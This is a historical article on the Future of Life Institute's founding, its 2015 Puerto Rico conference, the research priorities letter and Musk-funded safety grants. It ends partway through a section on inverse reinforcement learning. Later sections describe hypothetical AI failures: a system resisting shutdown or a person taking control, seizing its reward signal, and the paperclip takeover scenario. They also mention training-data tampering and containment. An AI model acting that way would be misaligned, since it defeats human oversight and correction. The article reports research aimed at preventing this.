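# The Future of Life Institute, 2014 to 2015: its founding, the Puerto Rico conference and the first AI safety grants

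## How the institute was founded in 2014

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in the Boston area in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Victoria Krakovna, then a doctoral student. Volunteers ran it at first. By the end of 2015 they had held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico, received $10 million from Elon Musk for research grants and organised an open letter against autonomous weapons.

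The founders worried about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic could pose such a risk, and so could a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If its designers gave a superintelligence a badly chosen goal, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. AI safety is research on making AI systems, from self-driving cars to hypothetical superintelligences, do what people intend and on preventing serious harm from them.

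### AI safety before 2015

Hardly anyone did this research for a living. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, was the most technical of the few groups that did. Its core goal since early 2013, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), was to help create a new field devoted to getting good outcomes from future AI with very general abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Tallinn had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Both studied AI as one danger among several. These groups were small, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a profile written after Musk's gift, puts the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each.

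Aguirre later remembered the field as "tiny communities" without funding, which did little actual research and did not really talk to each other. He was speaking in Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), a podcast in which the founders looked back on their progress, and a founder has some reason to make the earlier period look bad. The existential risk groups did share people. Moss (2014), in a note for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, lists Tegmark, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell as advisers to CSER. But GiveWell's figures support what Aguirre said about the lack of funding.

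Mainstream AI researchers had already considered the worry, and most of them had set it aside. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. After months of email and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

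The chairs were careful not to overstate that comparison. The biologists had met in a hurry, during a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI had progressed gradually, and many in the field found the pace disappointing. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions even suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But the panellists also saw value in more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, to minimise surprises. Much AI safety work has the same aim, though fear of extinction also motivates it.

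So the disagreement in 2009 was mostly about urgency. Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, said as much about five years later. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, he recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist. He then reported that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception had finally begun to work. Horvitz's view had changed less. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme of studies on AI's effects. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) included loss of control in its list of topics, but in the same memo he expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to matter more than such concerns.

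### How the founders met

The fullest account of the founding comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR has an interest in the story, since CFAR (2017) included FLI in a set of case studies on what its alumni went on to do.

Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre worked together on the 2011 conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research on basic questions in physics and cosmology and where Tegmark was scientific director. By 2013 they and Tegmark's wife, Chita-Tegmark, wanted to do more about existential risk. In March of that year Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark attended a CFAR workshop. In the autumn they got to know Boston's rationality community, a group that met through the website Less Wrong to practise thinking more clearly. Many of its members cared a great deal about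 existential risk.

That circle had held monthly meetups as early as 2010. In 2013 several of its members set up a shared house, modelled on similar houses in California and New York, and named it Citadel. They hosted visitors there and debated the biggest problems facing humanity. Krakovna was one of the first residents. She had attended a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in the summer of 2011, moved to Boston that autumn for her doctorate and started spending time with the people she had met at the workshop. She first met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited Citadel in autumn 2013.

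CFAR dates the founding to March 2014. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives May 2014 in its own timeline, *Our history*, where a single entry covers both the founding and the launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). March fits the other evidence better. On 22 April, a month before the launch, *We should take Skynet seriously*, a post by the blogger Wei, quoted an article by Hawking, Tegmark and others that already listed FLI among the institutes studying the risks of AI. Whoever wrote the timeline most likely merged the founding with the launch.

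CFAR also claims part of the credit, and Tegmark gave it some. "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute," he wrote for the case study, noting that four of the five founders were alumni. He added that meeting so many talented idealists had given him confidence that the plan could succeed. Krakovna's statement is more useful, because she considered what would have happened without the rationality community. She thought FLI probably would not have taken the form it did, and the AI safety conference of January 2015 might not have happened, but some of the founders would most likely have started some project against existential risk anyway.

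CFAR published both statements as evidence of its own impact, so it had little reason to look for people who thought the workshops made no difference. The case study has no comment from Aguirre, the only founder who was not an alumnus. Krakovna credits the whole community, of which CFAR was only a part. Crediting CFAR specifically depends on a second guess, by Jim Babcock, another Citadel resident and alumnus, that without CFAR the house would not have existed in 2013 and the Boston group would have been much less able to support a new institute. He may be right, but people in Boston were meeting before they went to any workshop.

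Some sort of institute looks likely to have been founded even without CFAR. Three of the founders had worked together in 2011, and Tallinn had already helped to found an existential risk centre. When the online magazine Edge asked in 2013 what people should be worried about, Tegmark (2013) replied in *Life As We Know It* that they were too complacent about losing life on "Spaceship Earth". The workshops plausibly changed who did the work, since they helped to bring some well-connected people in mid-career together with a group of younger ones who were willing to volunteer their evenings. That matters a lot for an organisation without staff, and "instrumental" seems a fair description of the workshops if it means only that.

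### The launch, the advisers and the volunteers

FLI launched publicly on Saturday 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", chaired by the actor Alan Alda. According to Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, the Harvard geneticists George Church and Ting Wu covered synthetic biology and personal genetics, and Andrew McAfee of MIT covered the economic gains and inequalities that digital technology brings. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn discussed the long-term future of AI.

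Like the panel, the mission statement was broad. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reprinted it a week later. It said FLI would encourage research and projects for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", and look for good ways for humanity to steer its own course as technology changed. It did not mention AI or extinction. By January 2015 the institute was stating its aim more bluntly to the press, and The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) quoted it as "to mitigate existential risks facing humanity".

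Tegmark, an MIT professor who had just published a popular book on cosmology, recruited most of the famous advisers. The scientific advisory board included Hawking, Russell and Church from early on, along with the actors Alda and Morgan Freeman. Tegmark already knew both actors, and the founders wanted Freeman for his experience in presenting science to the public. The astronomer Martin Rees is listed as an adviser in Galef (2014), in *November 2014 Newsletter*, and by January 2015 The Register also listed Musk. Local advisers came to meetings, and others helped with projects from a distance.

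Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, already supported several organisations that worked on existential risk. He and another donor, Matt Wage, provided FLI's seed funding. Aguirre taught physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and had organised things with Tegmark and Tallinn before. Chita-Tegmark came from psychology. In the 2016 podcast, she said she was interested in how new technologies change people and how people's biases cloud their judgement of what they build.

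Krakovna coordinated the volunteers while working on her doctorate. Some came from the rationality community, with Citadel as their base, and others came from universities and effective altruism groups, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Everyone could attend the general brainstorming meetings, and smaller groups met separately to work on projects. In the spring of 2014, the projects ranged from improving Wikipedia articles on existential risk to a plan for AI researchers to meet and draw up safety guidelines. People outside Boston also helped, for example with the website's design. FLI partnered with the Foundational Questions Institute on an essay contest, and the November newsletter, written by Galef, linked to the winning essays.

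FLI focused more on outreach and less on research than similar, older groups. The timing was good because MIRI cut back its own outreach during 2014 to concentrate on technical work. FLI was also the only one of these groups near Harvard and MIT.

### The warnings of 2014

While the volunteers were getting organised, newspapers began to cover the risks of AI. On 1 May 2014, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion piece by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek that used the Hollywood film Transcendence as a news hook. The earlier version that Wei had quoted was already out. The piece started from the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 idea that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. In the short term, the four scientists wrote, AI's effects depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".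 They compared humanity's approach to AI, more or less, to hearing from aliens who would arrive in a few decades and simply telling them to call when they got here.

They also complained that little serious research on these issues went on outside four non-profit institutes, the fourth of which was FLI. It was then a few weeks old and had not yet held a public event. Tegmark had co-written the piece, so the complaint partly promoted FLI, though it was accurate enough.

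Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, retold its best-known thought experiment. Somebody builds a machine with the harmless-looking goal of getting as many paper clips as possible. The machine works out that it could get more if it were smarter, so it improves its own algorithm until it is powerful enough to buy or steal paper clips at will, and perhaps to turn the whole earth into a factory for them. It doesn't need to hate anyone to do this. Bostrom wanted readers to consider a very powerful agent without common sense, rather than the science-fiction machine that somebody has to program for conquest. He wrote that people faced with an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb". The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016), which quotes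 the line, recalled that the book had caused an immediate stir among academics.

In August, Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, suggested on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported. On 24 October, someone in the audience at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics department asked him about AI. He guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. That comparison made headlines, including Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes a more practical remark that got less attention, in which he said he was increasingly inclined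 to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international.

Late in the year, Hawking repeated his warning in a BBC interview. According to The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, he said that AI, once people had developed it, "would take off on its own".

This was weaker evidence of expert opinion than it may seem. Of the people who made news, only Russell, the co-author of a leading textbook on AI, worked in the field; the others were physicists, a philosopher and an entrepreneur. Anyone who shared the AAAI panel's outlook would have seen this as another case of outsiders raising the alarm, though these outsiders were more famous. The people speaking out were also not very independent of each other. Tegmark had founded FLI, Hawking and Russell advised it, and Musk was on its board within three months of his remarks at MIT.

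In December, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2014), wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that the debate had begun in earnest and that the resources behind it were small but growing. He could not say whether the study of AI risk had progressed as far as research on ozone-destroying chemicals had by 1980, with a manageable problem ahead, or only as far as climate science had by 1975, when a few scientists had gathered an initial case but there was no consensus. FLI's volunteers were by then preparing the January conference, where the people who had raised the alarm would meet the AI researchers who doubted it.

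## The Puerto Rico conference and the research priorities letter

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics took part, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). Their task was to find research that would help people enjoy the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls.

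Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that the organisers had planned the event for at least six months without announcing it, and that they admitted no journalists. They also applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. After a year of headlines about demons and nuclear weapons, researchers had some reason to worry about how a newspaper might quote them. FLI later put the programme, the guests' biographies and many of the slides online, but the discussions stayed private, so it is hard to tell who changed their mind about what.

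### The organisers and the guests

Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI. They included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, as well as Google's research director Peter Norvig, Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. The other two members were Tegmark and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

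Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee, although both had studied the dangers for years. FLI probably wanted it that way, because researchers who had dismissed outsiders' warnings would find it harder to dismiss a conference that Norvig and Horvitz had helped organise. Both institutes still contributed. Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists the institute as an organiser and as author of the technical agenda, presumably because its researcher Daniel Dewey co-wrote the research document. According to CFAR, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that May, was heavily involved in MIRI's preparations.

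Tallinn paid for the meeting, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI's conference page also credits FLI and CSER with funding and support.

The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, about a quarter of whom worked for FLI, FHI, MIRI or CSER, or had founded one of them. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed the letter. This claim is a little weaker given that many of those present had needed no persuading. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists the participants. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks lay behind much of the recent progress in AI, are not on the list, but all three signed the letter. Their signatures are probably better evidence of its appeal than those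 of the people at the conference.

### The programme

Saturday morning began with overviews. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke about law, Brynjolfsson about economics, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta about how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell about the long-term future. Each theme then had its own three-hour session, with a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel. The programme also left more than two hours on Saturday and Sunday afternoons for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach.

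The first session was on economics. Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford discussed how to gain from AI without too much damage to the labour market. Osborne had co-written a well-known 2013 report on which jobs computers could take over. The economists Ajay Agrawal and Robin Hanson joined the panel, along with Brynjolfsson and Scott Phoenix, a founder of the AI company Vicarious.

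On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University discussed paths to human-level AI, including ordinary engineering and whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a human brain in software). The panellists were Sutton, Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi and FLI's Richard Mallah. The organisers asked everyone to leave questions about ethics and machines' goals until the afternoon.

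The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke. The panelists were Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

The last morning covered law and ethics. The speakers were the psychologist Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons, and the lawyer David Vladeck, who had written about liability for self-driving cars. Calo, AAAI's president Tom Dietterich and Google's general counsel Kent Walker joined the panel. The organisers wrote in the session's description that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, carmakers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than be thanked for saving 16,000 lives.

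### The dispute about an intelligence explosion

The Sunday afternoon session dealt with the possibility of an intelligence explosion, the question that most divided the guests. The argument for one came from Irving Good, who had reasoned that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

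Selman told Popular Science that month why he doubted it. Computers can solve many problems in principle but not in practice, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more variables. A machine that kept improving itself might therefore gain much less from each round than Good imagined. Selman also said that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood this a little better than newcomers did.

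His objection is strong against the claim that growth could be unlimited. It is weaker against the more modest claim that machines could far surpass people, because people can't solve such problems exactly either and rely on approximations. Dietterich and Horvitz seem to have recognized this difference in their October 2015 article *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits on learning and reasoning, but that a system that redesigned itself might still make significant jumps in ability.

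In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, most likely from the conference, Russell conceded that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent. But he argued that because breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, even a non-negligible possibility of it in the medium term was a reason to start work immediately.

### The letter and the attached document

FLI published the letter on 11 January, the date of Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The text, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs. The signatories note the progress in speech recognition, image classification and other tasks, and predict that AI's effect on society will grow. They think the end of disease and poverty is conceivable. They recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explain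 that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They refer to danger only as "potential pitfalls", without mentioning superintelligence or extinction, and do not ask anyone to slow down.

A longer document with the same main title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details. FLI's János Kramár and Mallah contributed heavily to the first draft, and many of the guests commented on it. AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, printed the final version in its winter issue, and it is also available online (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016).

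The short-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" covers three areas. In economics, it recommends forecasting which jobs computers will take over and in what order, studying policies such as a basic income, and developing better measures of welfare than GDP per head. In law and ethics, the questions are who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, how to protect privacy when AI can interpret camera footage and emails, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. In computer science, there are four questions about how a system might fail.

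The first is verification, or the question "Did I build the system right?" Engineers try to prove a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a self-driving car, φ might be that the road is dry and the sensors can see 100 metres ahead, and ψ that the car always stops before hitting anything in its lane. Programmers had already proved such statements for some ordinary software, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. A self-driving car is harder to verify because its designers only partly know its surroundings and because it learns. Learning theorists can sometimes guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will have an error rate of at most ε. But they mostly have to assume that all the examples come independently from the same source, which isn't true if a car learns to drive in sunshine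 and then drives in snow. Even when the assumption holds, a useful guarantee takes an impractical number of examples.

Validity is a separate question, "Did I build the right system?" A car with a flawless proof can still fail if φ is false, for example because there is ice on the road, or if ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger who tells a car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. The car follows the instruction literally and drives at 125 miles an hour (300 in their first version, in January). No proof can rule out this kind of failure entirely, since nobody has a formal definition of desirable behaviour to check the requirement against.

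Security means preventing unauthorized people from deliberately manipulating the system. Someone who breaks into the car's software could send it to the wrong place or disable its brakes. Verification helps because it removes many of the bugs that intruders exploit. Dietterich and Horvitz described a less familiar attack, in which someone could tamper with the examples a system learns from to change its later behavior without touching its program.

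The last area is control, and its question is "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The passenger in the speeding car wants to take the wheel, but this is hard for someone who has not been watching the road and doesn't know what is going on. Dietterich and Horvitz note that some airline accidents happened when pilots took over from the autopilot and misunderstood the situation. Engineers therefore need to design the handover as carefully as the automated driving.

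### The same questions for more powerful AI

In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues asked the same four questions about systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Such a system might rewrite its own code, and its designers would want proof that each new version was still safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this, because a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A program therefore can't, in the obvious way, certify a successor that reasons the same way it does.

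The validity problem also gets worse. Nobody can write down everything that people want, and even a literal version of the law would not be enough, because legislators assume that sensible humans will interpret it. A very capable system that learns from rewards might take control of the reward signal. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and works out what they prefer. In the airport example, it might infer from how people drive that passengers care about arriving safely as well as on time.

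For security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests "containers" that keep an untrustworthy system away from the outside world. For control, it takes up an argument by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a system choosing the actions most likely to complete its task will usually avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. Unlike today's self-driving cars, a powerful enough system might therefore resist a person trying to take control. The paper calls a system without this tendency "corrigible" and says that research on how to build one looks tractable.

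"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares early work on superintelligence safety to home insurance, which people buy although their house will probably never burn down. It also cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible. It doesn't show how likely superintelligence is, and AI researchers have a long record of erring in the other direction, predicting breakthroughs that always seemed 10 or 20 years away. Still, the paper asks only for a modest investment, and the insurance argument seems good enough to justify that.

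### How people who disagreed could sign together

The four questions were diplomatically useful because people worried about superintelligence and people worried about self-driving cars could both want research on verification or control. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also quoted the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, so sceptics could see their view represented. Its references included at least six technical reports from MIRI, whose work had rarely appeared alongside mainstream research.

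Signatories understood the letter differently. Selman told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the fears that journalists were spreading and to draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. Superintelligence was one possible worry, he said, but "not that big of a worry for us". Cecilia Tilli of FHI, who had been in San Juan, described the letter in Slate as a call to change research priorities. She also attributed to it the claim that AI researchers aim above all to build systems that act at or above human level. The letter mentions systems that perceive and act, but it does not mention human-level ability.

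Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided coverage of the risks cast doubt on the field. The article was headlined "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So".

Journalists misread the letter and missed its compromise, though they were partly right about FLI's interest in superintelligence. BBC News wrongly reported that experts had pledged "to rein in AI research". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters wrote almost only about superintelligence, when FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Popular Science criticized other journalists at length for this. After Musk promised FLI $10 million for research, the magazine added a note admitting that it might have underplayed FLI's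 interest in superintelligence.

### The reply from AAAI's president

On 26 January, two weeks after the letter came out, Dietterich and Horvitz, who had been among the first to sign it, gave their own view in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a guest post for an American computing organisation. They described what AI already did for people and remarked that new technologies naturally bring new anxieties. They then listed three risks that deserved more work: programming errors, cyberattacks and systems that take instructions too literally. They wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

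Readers of Less Wrong argued about whether the post played down the risk from superintelligence. One reader, in a post later retitled *(misleading title removed)*, complained that the pair had ignored the main point, which is that superintelligence would make control a different and harder problem. The reader added that a system that checks whether an order is reasonable needs common sense, which nobody knew how to build. A commenter called jsteinhardt, presumably the doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, who had been at the conference, replied that the excerpt was misleading, and the reader changed the title.

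The complaint about superintelligence was fair, but the post did not contradict the letter. Dietterich and Horvitz had signed a call for research on robust AI, and they repeated that call in the post. In the October article, they dropped the line about science fiction and wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control, even if they themselves thought the danger slight and distant. They also asked for deeper study of superintelligence. It is unclear whether the conference influenced these changes, but Horvitz had been saying similar things since 2009.

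### Signatures and effects

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed over 70 signatories on 11 January, and press reports gave over 150 a day later. When AI Magazine printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor gave the number as nearly 7,000. Russell and his co-authors gave over 8,000 in the version they posted online in February 2016, and FLI's counter is now at 11,251. Anyone could sign, and by the winter the list included filmmakers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. The names at the top were more important than the total. Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman came first, with Musk and Hawking much further down.

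People could sign without believing that AI threatened anyone's survival, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of opinion on that question. The letter could, however, make the subject respectable. One sign of this comes from Open Philanthropy, which later added money to FLI's grants. Its staff understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), had contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's own call for proposals in an NSF call on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence on government research calls than it had expected.

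The account is second-hand, and FLI's staff reviewed it before publication. Dietterich and Horvitz had also recommended self-monitoring, so the NSF might have become interested without the letter. Still, it is a specific claim about a named official, and most open letters have no comparable evidence of influence.

Krakovna met DeepMind's leaders at the conference, and CFAR reports that this eventually led to her job on the company's AI safety team.

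## Musk's $10 million and the first grant round

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published the research priorities letter, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for AI safety research. He had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter, and he gave the letter as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

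The letter gave Musk a group of respected researchers who wanted to work on AI safety. It probably didn't convince him that AI was dangerous, because he had been saying so since the previous August. CSER (2015), which Musk advised, said most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

### The terms of the gift

FLI planned to spend $6 million in the first round and keep $4 million for later. According to Open Philanthropy, Musk's money came on the condition that FLI spread the $6 million evenly over three years.

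With $2 million available in each of three years, FLI could allocate the whole $6 million only if every project ran for three years. If it filled the first year's $2 million and a quarter of that went to one-year projects, for example, $500,000 would be left over in each of the next two years.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money in a donor-advised fund. FLI chose the projects and recommended them to the foundation, which paid the researchers' institutions a year at a time. Researchers had to report on their progress before FLI would renew a grant.

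### The competition

FLI issued its request for proposals (RFP) on 22 January, a week after Musk's announcement. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes two kinds of grant. A project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support a small team for up to three years. A centre grant of up to about $1.5 million would set up an AI policy research centre to forecast how AI might develop under different rules and compare how well governments could enforce those rules.

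Applicants had to work on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable than it was then. It also wanted projects that ordinary funders, such as the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the American military's research agency, were unlikely to support. Universities could take at most 15% for overhead, the general costs of buildings and administration, which is much less than many American universities charge.

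Anyone could apply, with or without academic credentials. But FLI expected some researchers to present their usual work as safety research. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers for applicants, it called this "fishing for money" and promised not to fund it.

Applicants first submitted a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. Nearly 300 met the deadline of 1 March. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total they requested as $105 million and the number of reviewers as 16. The first-round reviewers were mostly professors of AI, law and economics. FLI then invited the more promising applicants to send full proposals by 17 May, with a limit of 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed these, and a panel made the final decisions in late June.

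FLI announced 37 awards in a press release dated 1 July (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the awards totalled about 6% of the money requested.

### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy had named AI risk as a priority in March 2015 and was following the competition closely. Its programme officer Howie Lempel and one of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, read the first-round proposals and concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to reject several promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the June meeting it settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

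This was the first call meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy was also concerned that good researchers who got nothing might lose interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy's money had no yearly limit, so FLI could support shorter projects without leaving part of Musk's gift unused. Lempel also helped with this problem by redesigning the budgets of about ten projects, some of which then spread their spending over a longer period.

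Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. Near the end of the first round he argued for 11 proposals that, in Open Philanthropy's view, would probably have failed without him. Ten advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that his presence had helped. That is some evidence, but Amodei was a panellist himself, and four out of ten is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other finalists won grants.

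### How FLI divided the money

The largest award by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. FHI and CSER shared the grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that it would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. The remaining awards were 32 project grants, totalling $4.76 million, and four grants for conferences and education.

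The call for proposals included a very rough forecast of how much each area would get. The table compares that forecast with the awards, grouped by what each researcher proposed to do.

| Area | Forecast | Actual | Recipients (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% | Russell 343, Rossi 275, Liang 255, Ermon 250, Fallenstein 250, Evans 227, Conitzer 200, Dietterich 200, Parkes 200, Platzer 200, Veloso 200, Weld 200, Wellman 200, Steunebrink 197, Ziebart 134, Li 122, Aiken 101, Ouyang 100, Rubinstein 99, Herd 98, Christiano 50, Weller 50, Kumar 37, Selman 25, Sotala 20 |
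| Policy and forecasting | 20% | 26% | Bostrom 1,500, Cotton-Barratt 120, Baum 100, Grace 49 |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 7% | Roff 137, Wooldridge 125, Asaro 117, Webb 76 |
| Conferences and education | 15% | 7% | Wallach 180, Salamon 112, Steinhardt 88, Vardi 69 |

Some projects fit more than one category. Conitzer, Rossi and Weld are computer scientists who wanted to build ethical rules into machines. If their projects count as ethics, the computer science share falls to 50% and the share for law, ethics and economics rises to 17%, almost exactly what FLI had expected.

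The grants on the list total $6.70 million. FLI rounded this to "about $7 million" in July and put the total at $7.1 million in its annual report. The *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page on its website now lists $6.5 million.

Many of the winners already had ties to FLI. Russell and Rossi, who received the two largest project grants, sat on its scientific advisory board. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER. At least seven recipients had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and their grants make up 38% of the total. Some overlap was hard to avoid because few people worked on the subject and FLI had just invited many of them to the conference. Open Philanthropy, which was not fully independent because it helped fund the round, saw all the proposals and the panel's written reports. It thought the panel had judged consistently on quality and hadn't unduly favoured either mainstream academics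 or the existing safety groups.

### Learning what people want

Three of the teams worked on inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring people's preferences from what they do. One way to do this is with Bayes' rule. The system starts with some guesses about what a person might want and updates them each time the person makes a choice:

P(preferences | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences) × P(preferences)

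The first term on the right is the probability that someone with those preferences would make those choices. To calculate it, the system needs a model of how people decide, and the usual models assumed that people plan perfectly. If someone finishes a tax return at midnight on the day of the deadline, a system using one of these models infers that they wanted to do it at midnight.

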